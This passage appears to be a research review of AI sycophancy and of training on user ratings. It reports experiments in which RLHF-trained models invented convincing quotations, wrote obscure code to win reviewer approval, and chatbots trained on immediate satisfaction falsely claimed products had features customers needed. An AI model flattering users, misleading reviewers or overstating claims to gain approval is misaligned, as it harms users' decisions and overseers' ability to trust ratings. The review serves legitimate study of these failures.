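User preference still guides smaller choices. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the default time that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reasoning model, spends on a problem, because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. The company says it runs experiments to balance speed against quality. Users easily notice a delay, but they may miss an error that more thinking would have caught. In March an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Rewarding a model for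 return visits could easily produce such phrases, though OpenAI didn't explain their origin in the release notes. Staff had similarly objected that HH was too eager to keep people talking.

OpenAI's process had changed by May 2026, when GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users hold long, difficult conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and a grader checks every answer. The new model did somewhat worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI then looked for undesirable responses during online experiments, found no increase, and released the model. In April 2025 it had also released a model after a discouraging sign before launch and a reassuring trial with users, but the later trial measured the behaviour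 that had raised concern as well as how users responded to the model.

The simulated deployments described earlier could also catch a model like HH, because they show how a candidate would respond in real conversations before any user sees it. OpenAI has tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with its GPT-5 reasoning models, and it recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking. The method would reveal excessive praise if the graders looked for it. Dependence that builds over weeks would be much harder to detect, because the method generates only one new answer per conversation and the user never replies to it.

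## Experiments on whether people prefer agreeable assistants

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update, so the trial couldn't show how much of HH's popularity came from flattery. Researchers can better isolate the effect of flattery by giving the same model different instructions, randomly assigning people to the resulting versions and comparing their ratings.

### Advice about personal conflicts

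*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either endorsed the poster's actions or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved of those actions.

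The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were with the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
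| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the sycophantic answers about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the tone and live-chat experiments, they were also 13% more likely to say they would return. Sycophantic answers lowered their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 28%, 21% and 10% across the experiments. People in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. After a critical reply from the AI, 75% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

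The published margin of error for quality in the live chat implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the gap of 0.46 is about a third of a standard deviation. An A/B test with about 150 users on each version would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. A company with millions of users could therefore detect a much weaker preference.

In the experiment that varied tone, a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on ratings of quality, people's willingness to return or how right they felt. People were apparently responding to the endorsement, and a kinder tone didn't make criticism noticeably more popular.

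Many participants described the sycophantic version as objective, fair or honest. But people can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than chatbots designed to avoid it. People giving a thumbs up aren't asked about sycophancy, but a developer could add that question. Two model versions being considered for release would probably be harder to tell apart than these chatbots were.

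Cheng and colleagues compared endorsing replies only with disapproving ones. They left out neutral replies because participants often took them as approval. The participants' ratings could therefore reflect a liking for flattery, a dislike of being criticized, or both.

In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal situation with sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o, for three turns each and without labels. When asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. In a separate three-week trial,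 participants who talked to the sycophantic version consistently found their conversations more helpful than those who talked to the neutral one did, so the preference didn't seem to depend on novelty.

However, the neutral version was less agreeable than ordinary GPT-4o because the researchers removed validating language from its answers in a second step. A developer deciding whether to make an ordinary model more flattering needs a comparison with the ordinary model.

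### Four personas of one model

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made that comparison with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They wrote three system prompts and used no system prompt for the baseline. In the objective prompt, they told the model to put accuracy before agreement and to hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The soft-sycophantic prompt allowed gentle disagreement after some affirmation. In the hard-sycophantic prompt, they told the model never to say the user was wrong.

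The researchers first tested the personas without human participants. They asked the knowledge questions in MMLU-Pro without hinting at the user's opinion. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, they let the model answer and then repeatedly challenged it in favour of a different answer. The last two columns show how much higher people in a separate study rated each persona than the objective one, on a five-point scale and after statistical adjustment.

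| Persona | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Accuracy on TruthfulQA after pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The prompts barely changed which questions the model could answer when nobody challenged it, but they did change whether it kept its answer when challenged. The 8.7% largely reflects the model following its prompt, which told it to defer to the user even against its own knowledge.

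The ratings come from 200 people, about 50 per persona, who discussed three policy questions with the model: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The discussions averaged 3.4 exchanges. People rated the objective persona significantly lower than each of the others on respect and satisfaction, and about half a point lower than the baseline on trust.

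This is good evidence that an assistant can lose approval by being more independent, but it doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The participants never saw the TruthfulQA conversations, and the policy questions had no correct answers. The objective prompt also told the model to skip unnecessary praise, to be brief and to point out flawed assumptions even when nobody had asked. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate disagreement from how the model expressed it.

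Some of the dissatisfaction may be a sign of a useful conversation, because people who have just become less sure of their opinion may enjoy the discussion less, whether or not the doubt was warranted. People became less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% for the baseline, although the overall test across personas fell just short of significance after correction for multiple outcomes.

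Neither sycophantic persona got significantly higher ratings than the baseline. Subtracting the adjusted figures puts the hard-sycophantic persona 0.03 points above the baseline on respect and 0.12 below it on satisfaction. The published margins of error for comparisons with the objective persona are about 0.25 to 0.3 points. If the same margins apply here, the hard-sycophantic persona is unlikely to beat the baseline on satisfaction by more than about 0.2 points. A study of this size can't rule out a smaller advantage, because even before correcting for multiple comparisons, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 0.4 points.

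The baseline may also have had little room to become more flattering. When users said they really liked a poem, argument or piece of mathematics, the baseline's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The figure was 90.4% for the hard-sycophantic persona and 65.2% for the objective persona.

Naveed and Fain also tested whether more critical feedback helps people write. Another 198 people each drafted two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Each person asked one of the personas for feedback at least twice and revised the drafts themselves. A language model then graded the drafts from 0 to 5, with no information about which persona had helped.

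The emails improved by 0.34 points on average with the objective persona, 0.32 with the soft-sycophantic one, 0.29 with the baseline and 0.24 with the hard-sycophantic one. After adjustment for the first drafts, final quality didn't differ detectably between the groups. The objective persona's estimated advantage over the baseline was 0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.18. The top of that interval is about 60% of the average improvement, so the study could have missed a worthwhile benefit. The task was also easy for many participants, as 64% described their English as advanced. People who worked with the objective persona revised more, adding about 15 words per email, compared with 7 among those who worked with the soft-sycophantic persona.

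### When people want a good decision

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that measured more precisely whether extra flattery pleases people. In it, 1,510 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or sharing it with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Then, before making some of the decisions, they chatted for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, which had been given either a baseline prompt meant to imitate ChatGPT or a more sycophantic one.

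On average, 62% of the considerations the baseline version raised already supported the way the person was leaning, and the sycophantic prompt increased this to 77%. People rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant, but all three run against the idea that people want more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already supply about as much validation as users want.

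The baseline version's advice was also useful despite its ordinary level of sycophancy. On tasks with a correct answer, chatting with it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat. Across all tasks, it brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82% of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected it to push them apart. The more sycophantic version brought them only 0.03 standard deviations closer, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

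Whether people prefer agreement may therefore depend on what they want from the conversation. Someone describing a quarrel wants to be understood and has a reputation to defend, while someone estimating the tax on a bonus wants the right number. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) is consistent with this. Novices working on a machine-learning problem rated a less sycophantic chatbot higher on the alternative ideas it offered, how much they felt they had improved and how engaged they were.

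Correcting a participant could still lower their opinion of the chatbot. One participant was convinced that a model wasn't overfitting, which means learning accidents of the training data instead of general patterns. The less sycophantic chatbot explained that the model was overfitting, but the participant kept the mistaken belief and gave the chatbot a low score for reliability.

HH is harder to reconcile with these results, because ChatGPT's users liked it and it was more sycophantic than the version they had. OpenAI's trial was presumably large enough to detect a small preference, and people bring more personal matters to ChatGPT than to a paid experiment about investments. Training on users' reactions, as with HH, can also teach a model the forms of agreement that people enjoy most. The researchers wrote their prompts in advance and didn't adjust them to raise ratings, so their instructions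 to flatter may have been a less effective way to make a model popular.

### Training a model to be warm

The persona experiments were about the ratings people give. Whether selecting for likability harms accuracy also depends on whether likability and accuracy conflict among the variants a developer trains, as they do in the worked example. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this by training five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, to be warmer. They took 1,617 conversations between real users and ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the answers in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained each model on the rewritten answers.

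The researchers tested the original and warm models on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. In some questions, the user also mentioned their feelings or stated a mistaken belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 percentage points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
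| The question and a false belief | 11.0 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The original models had error rates of 4 to 35%, so an increase of 7.4 points is large. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026) illustrates the change with the myth that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm model called coughing "an interesting response".

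A developer who relied on ordinary tests would have missed most of this. Warm and original models scored about the same on general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, whose warm version scored 8.6 points lower on general knowledge.

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The researchers concluded that warmth, rather than further training in general, probably caused the loss of accuracy.

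Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They assembled a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and used it to train three models of about 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on warm rewrites of the answers and another on the original answers. On the three factual tests that both teams used (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA), accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points after training on the warm answers and 6.3 points after training on the originals, so warmth added no damage on average. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to a mismatch between long, casual conversations and short test questions.

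Each explanation could be right in its own setting. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations and only small models, which may be easier to damage. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison on larger models, and training on the same conversations with cold answers did little harm. But cold rewrites also differ from warm ones in directness and length, so they aren't a perfect control. Training the larger models on the original, warm and cold answers would help settle the matter. The evidence shows that making a model warmer can reduce its accuracy, but researchers still dispute how much of the loss comes from the warmth itself.

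### Models that are both warm and accurate

If the loss comes mainly from the training data, a developer should be able to avoid it with better data. Shi and colleagues built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, including mathematics, medical questions and requests for emotional support. After training on a version in which every answer was warm, Llama's average empathy score for counselling answers rose from 3.47 to 3.61, and its accuracy on the same three factual tests didn't change. A small DeepSeek model's empathy score rose from 3.55 to 3.64, and it lost at most 2 points on any of the three tests. Qwen's empathy score, which had been the highest before training, fell from 3.95 to 3.56.

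These gains in empathy are small and uneven. The researchers also trained their own empathy raters and used two language models as judges. By those measures, the version trained on warm answers was the most empathetic in 17 of 18 comparisons, and the exception was one of the six comparisons for Qwen.

The warm models were more likely to contradict their own beliefs under pressure, a problem the factual tests didn't detect. On MASK, which tests for this, Llama's score fell from 50% to 27%, Qwen's from 31% to 22% and DeepSeek's from 68% to 55%. Scores were better when Shi and colleagues matched the tone to the task, with warm answers for emotional support, firm ones for mistaken beliefs and direct ones for mathematics. Qwen's score then rose to 51%, and Llama and DeepSeek lost only 6 to 8 points. On a separate test of sycophancy, every model still agreed with the user more than 90% of the time.

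So, at least at this small size, a model can become somewhat warmer without losing factual accuracy, but keeping it honest under pressure takes separate work. The empathy scores came from automated raters, so they don't show whether users would have preferred the warmer models.

Conlon and Schwardmann's data include a comparison of two released models, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o. Likability and capability probably both rose from the older model to the newer one. Participants, who didn't know which model they were using, rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful and 0.12 points more enjoyable, and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to use it again. The gap in usefulness is more than twice the effect of the sycophantic prompt. The ChatGPT users who protested at the loss of GPT-4o had grown attached to it over months, and the experiment's three-minute chats about a tax bill were too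 short for that kind of attachment to form.

### From personas to trained variants

A system prompt can change how a model behaves while leaving its knowledge almost intact, as the near-identical MMLU-Pro scores show. With random assignment, any difference in ratings must come from something the prompt changed. Personas are therefore a good way to study how people react to agreement, criticism or praise. The results also apply directly to a developer choosing between two system prompts for a product.

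These experiments reveal much less about the correlation between likability and accuracy among trained variants, because the researcher decides how the personas differ. Across Naveed and Fain's four personas, satisfaction and accuracy under pressure have a correlation of −0.60, well below the −1/3 at which selection started to reduce accuracy in the worked example. Without the objective persona, the correlation is +0.51. Neither figure is a usable estimate, because they rest on only four and three points, and satisfaction hardly differed among the other three personas. But the change of sign shows that the result depends strongly on which versions are compared. A developer could face a conflict between likability and accuracy if the finalists include a blunt, independent model, but not if they are all about as agreeable as the current model.

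Training can also change a model in ways that a prompt doesn't. When Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt to ask for warmth, accuracy usually fell less than it did after training, and the drop was less consistent across models and tests. Shi and colleagues found that one such prompt raised a small Llama model's score on school mathematics from 39% to 65% but lowered its score on medical reasoning from 43% to 22%. On GPT-4o-mini, the same prompt cut accuracy on trivia from 73% to 62%. A prompt that asked for warmth about feelings and directness about facts produced the best trivia score of the eight prompts they tried. Because the effects of prompting vary so much, they are a poor guide to the effects of training.

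A developer could measure the correlation between ratings and errors with variants it already has. It could give each variant to a random group of users, include some tasks with known answers, and record the ratings and errors in the same conversations. None of these experiments did this with variants competing for release.

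## Training on quick ratings and on ratings given after the outcome

Developers also train models on quick ratings, which may make the models' errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this by having reviewers judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF (training on human preferences). Reviewers had three minutes for each question about a long text and ten minutes for each program. They approved more of the answers written after the training, although the share of correct answers barely changed.

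The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of passages about 5,000 tokens long, or around 3,750 words. The researchers kept two options for each question, the right one and the most popular wrong one. The model chose one and argued for it. A reviewer with access to the passage then decided which option was right. Reading a passage takes about a quarter of an hour, so in three minutes a reviewer could only skim it or search for the relevant part. For programming, the model wrote solutions to problems from APPS, a set of coding exercises, and reviewers could run each program on their own inputs.

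The reviewers had a financial reason to be careful. The 35 people who judged the reading answers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs and could earn $9 for a confident correct judgment. The researchers had dropped candidates who were careless or cheated in practice rounds, and they didn't tell reviewers which version of the model had written an answer.

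Paying people to rate every answer during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For the reading task, they built one reward model from 38,716 Chatbot Arena votes and another from 8,525 human judgments of answers to similar questions. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward correlated with reviewers' verdicts at .59, close to the .63 correlation between one reviewer's verdicts and another's.

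| | Reading, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | Reading, trained on judgments of similar answers | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong judgments by reviewers | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that reviewers approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On these, false approvals rose by 23.5 and 24.1 points for reading and by 18.3 points for programming. In the middle column, reviewers were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

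The reviewers tried just as hard with the trained model as with the earlier version. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540). Depending on the task, between 71% and 90% of reviewers made more errors when judging the trained model, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible people.

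Training changed how the models presented their errors. The trained reading models invented more convincing statistics and quotations, and they argued consistently for one option, while the original models sometimes switched between the two. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but had fewer of the obvious mistakes that reviewers looked for first. In one case, its program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but its clear layout let the reviewer find the error.

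Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness then improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and false approvals increased far less than with the other models. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the other models to mislead.

The researchers kept the time limits fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how much a longer review would help. More time would probably help a lot with reading, because the right answers in QuALITY come from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. It may help less with programs. Reviewers could run the code and used about nine of their ten minutes, but they approved faulty programs because they ran only a few simple tests.

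### The stories that the models never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems in the reading experiment. The training program cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the shortened passages, and it labeled 86 to 89% of them as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward models never received the passage. The language model therefore usually had to guess, and the reward models could score only how plausible its argument sounded.

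The model's answers fit this diagnosis. The starting version that Wen and colleagues published chose option B 88.5% of the time. The models that Chandna and colleagues produced by repeating the training chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then fixed the setup that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story, and replaced Llama 2, which can't process texts that long, with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before it answered, and wrote a new prompt instructing the reward model to judge correctness and distrust quotations that didn't match the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original setup, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, the same as guessing.

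Because Chandna and colleagues had changed several things at once, they ran a further test with the new model and prompts but with the stories cut and hidden again. Accuracy stayed near 50%, so the improvement depended on the full story. However, they define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and that no longer happened. They attribute all the reward hacking in the original setup to the missing text, but in this test it disappeared while the text was still missing. Their definition is also narrow, because it excludes cases where the reward rises and accuracy stays flat. Such cases would still resemble what Wen and colleagues reported, which was more approval without more correct answers.

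Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study and retested only one of the three training setups. In the programming experiment, the training program cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the programming result.

Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the re-examination that they built flaws into the reward models on purpose, to imitate flawed human supervision, and never prompted the language models to deceive people or rewarded them for doing so. They left the passage out because real people with limited time can't check a long article. They also say that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that companies with less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic may still have this problem.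 They maintain that the deception was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

The argument about hurried people has some merit. Even with the passage on screen, reviewers judged the original models' answers correctly only 57 to 59% of the time, not much better than guessing. But the 2024 paper doesn't give this as its reason. Its list of training data shows that the reward model received only the question, the options and the argument, yet it presents the training as a standard pipeline and doesn't explain the omission. A rater's lack of time also doesn't explain why the model itself didn't receive most of the story.

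The reading experiment therefore can't show that ordinary RLHF leaves accuracy unchanged, because the model had little chance to become more accurate. The reviewer measurements are still valid. Reviewers who had the whole passage approved 65 to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers, up from 41 to 47% before training. Evidently, a model trained with a judge that can't check anything can learn arguments that also persuade people who can check but have only three minutes. The programming result is also fairly reliable, unless the shortened problem descriptions matter more than Chandna and colleagues expect.

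The retest is encouraging for developers who rely on quick votes. It used a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, and training raised accuracy once that model was given the story and a prompt about correctness. Giving raters and reward models the evidence they need may therefore matter at least as much as giving them more time.

### Foresight and hindsight

Supplying the missing text works when the evidence already exists, but someone who rates advice about a purchase or a job offer can't look up how it will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters the outcome before asking for a rating. A rating given after seeing the outcome is a hindsight rating. The method is called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation because a language model simulates the outcome, so nobody has to wait for a real one.

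Their argument rests on a distinction between foresight value and hindsight value:

foresight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from the rater's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from a world model that receives no part of the conversation

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as one in which a television has 8K resolution. U(s) is how well the user does in that state, given their decision, and E is the average weighted by probability. A world model predicts what will happen.

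Suppose a television has a 10% chance of having 8K. A customer who needs 8K gets a utility of 1 from buying a set that has it, −1 from buying one that doesn't, and 0 from buying nothing. If the chatbot honestly says that 8K is unlikely, the customer buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If the chatbot oversells the television, the customer becomes 90% sure that it has 8K and buys it. The foresight value, which uses the customer's belief, is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a rating at the end of the conversation rewards the overselling. The hindsight value, which uses the true probability, is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so a rating after the outcome penalises it.

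This can work even if the world model is inaccurate. If it put the chance of 8K at 30%, the hindsight value of overselling would still be negative, at −0.4. At 60%, the value would be +0.2, and training would reward a bad recommendation. But the chatbot would still have no incentive to inflate the customer's expectations, because the simulation is separate from the conversation and praising the television more wouldn't raise that 60%.

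Liang and colleagues also work out how far ahead a rater has to look. They assume that each later step counts for a fraction γ of the one before. A rater who sees N steps of the outcome can then misjudge the difference between two conversations by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, this limit is 9 when N is zero, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. If γ is 0.99, which gives distant consequences more weight, the limit starts at 99 and is still about 60 after 50 steps. Looking a short way ahead can therefore be enough for a purchase that either meets the customer's needs or doesn't, but not for something like emotional dependence, which builds up slowly.

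### Training a shop assistant

The researchers tested the idea mainly in a simulated shop. The training goes as follows:

1. A program picks a type of product and generates three items, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot receives the full list. The customer sees at most the prices.
2. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, plays a customer with one firm requirement. It talks to the chatbots of two shops and decides what to buy from each, if anything.
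3. The world model simulates whether the purchased item meets the requirement, and the simulated customer receives the result.
4. The simulated customer chooses the shop whose service was more satisfactory.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 such choices, either through a reward model or directly.

For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots without the third step, so the simulated customer chose between the shops right after the conversations. They call this version RLHF, although no humans gave ratings during training in either version.

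They scored each decision by its true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable item scores the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price the customer paid.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs 8K resolution and wants the cheapest television that has it. The table gives the utilities if option B turns out not to have 8K.

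| Choice | Price | 8K, according to the chatbot's data | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1,860 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| Option B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| Option C | $1,438 | Yes | 1 |
| Nothing | – | – | 0 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that option B had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended option C. Under the same rule, buying option B makes sense only if the chance that it has 8K is at least 87%, because the −1 for an unsuitable set outweighs the saving. An honest chatbot could have mentioned option B as a possible bargain, but only if it also said that the resolution was unknown.

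In the simulation, training Llama 2 7B on immediate ratings through a reward model produced average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average true utility of −0.71. True utility is negative only for an unsuitable purchase, so between 71% and 86% of the simulated customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Training on hindsight ratings, given after the outcome, produced satisfaction of 0.41 and true utility of 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, which fits the argument that the world model doesn't have to be accurate.

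Training directly on the choices, without a reward model, did less harm (a true utility of −0.51 with immediate ratings). This may be because a chatbot trained against a reward model keeps generating new answers and so has more chances to find ones that exploit the reward model.

The damage also spread beyond shopping. On a test of whether a model can recognise made-up answers, Llama 3 8B scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate ratings and 58% after training with hindsight. A measure of sycophancy moved in the same direction but only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.700 with immediate ratings and to 0.667 with hindsight. (Higher is worse.)

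### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots, both versions of Llama 3 8B, with 200 people. Each participant got a shopping task that required a particular feature, and chose questions about that feature or the price from a menu. The researchers had generated the chatbot's replies beforehand. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

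| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings differ by only 0.05 points, with a margin of error of about 0.28, so it is unclear which chatbot people liked better at first. In the ratings given after the outcome, the chatbot with hindsight training scored 1.06 points higher, with a margin of about 0.37.

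Suppose these gaps are exactly right and a developer runs an A/B test to choose between the two chatbots. With immediate ratings, the test would need about 6,200 users on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and it would then favour the chatbot that gives worse advice. With hindsight ratings, it would need only about 25 users on each version and would favour the better chatbot.

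Immediate ratings were also a poor guide to which individual conversations had gone well. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between participants' first ratings and their true utility for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, but they did find one for the chatbot trained with hindsight. Training on a rating can therefore make that rating less informative, much as OpenAI's reward for thumbs up made thumbs ratings a poor test of HH.

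The study is weaker evidence that hindsight ratings are accurate in general. Buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, which is also the main component of true utility. Someone who has just learned that a television lacks the one feature they needed will naturally give a lower rating. The 200 participants also shared only ten shopping tasks, so an unusually bad reply in one or two could have affected the averages. Participants saw the outcome one screen later, in a study that took about five minutes. After a real purchase, a developer would have to wait days or weeks and persuade the buyer to come back and give a rating.

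### What the chatbot claimed and what it knew

A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined how training on immediate satisfaction changes a chatbot's claims. It used 3,600 versions of the shopping tasks and focused on the cheapest item, since customers would most like to hear that it has the feature they want. The chatbot's data listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or didn't mention it. A language model sorted the chatbot's replies by what they claimed. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

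| The feature in the chatbot's data | Claimed it was present, before training | Claimed it was present, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In this test, where the three cases were equally common, the chatbot's data supported 73% of its positive claims before the training and 39% afterwards. A chatbot that always claimed the feature was present would reach 33%, so after the training, a customer learned very little from being told that a product had the feature.

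The researchers also gave the model multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probability it assigned to each answer as an estimate of its beliefs. These estimates stayed much closer to the truth than its claims did. The training apparently left the model's knowledge mostly intact but made its claims to customers less consistent with that knowledge. A multiple-choice test could easily miss this problem, just as ordinary benchmarks missed most of the errors that warm models made.

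A developer could catch a false claim, though, by comparing what the chatbot says with the product data. This check takes little effort, needs no simulated customer and works before anyone buys anything. The published studies compare hindsight training only with training on immediate ratings and with the untrained model, so they don't show whether it works better than rewarding accurate claims. Where reliable product data exist, the simpler check may be enough. Hindsight training has a clearer advantage when every statement is true but the advice is still bad, for instance when a chatbot leaves out a drawback.

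### Limits of simulated hindsight

Hindsight ratings also can't penalise a chatbot for hiding a better alternative if the rater never hears about it. Liang and colleagues report such a failure in *RLHS*. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A ($950) and B ($770) had them, and the data for option C ($584) didn't mention them. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that only option A would do. The customer bought it, for a utility of 770 / 950 = 0.81, and never found out about option B. In this version of the method, which the researchers call partial hindsight, the customer learns only about the item they bought.

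The researchers also tested oracle hindsight, a version that reveals the features of all the items. This information is easy to provide in a simulated shop with three products, but a person who has taken a job rarely learns how the other offer would have worked out.

The simulated raters need more testing too. In a separate study, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of shops, and the majority agreed with the language model's choice every time. Because there were only ten pairs, this result is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 69%. The language model also chose the same purchases as people 95% of the time. These were simple decisions with one stated requirement, and agreement could be much lower on questions about health, money or relationships, where people differ in what they want.

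The chatbots had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading companies' released models have. Larger models might be less likely to tell blunt falsehoods about a television's resolution, or better at telling subtle ones. The researchers also tested restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, and got similar results. But those tasks had the same structure as the shop task, with three options and a table of features, so they add little evidence about open-ended advice.

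Luck also makes hindsight ratings less reliable outside shopping. A product's features are fixed, so a bad outcome from a purchase means the customer had bad information or made a bad choice. Sound medical or financial advice can still turn out badly, and reckless advice can turn out well, so a developer would need more ratings to tell two models apart. If evaluators judge advice only by its result, training on their ratings could also make a model less likely to recommend sensible risks.

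### Longer consequences

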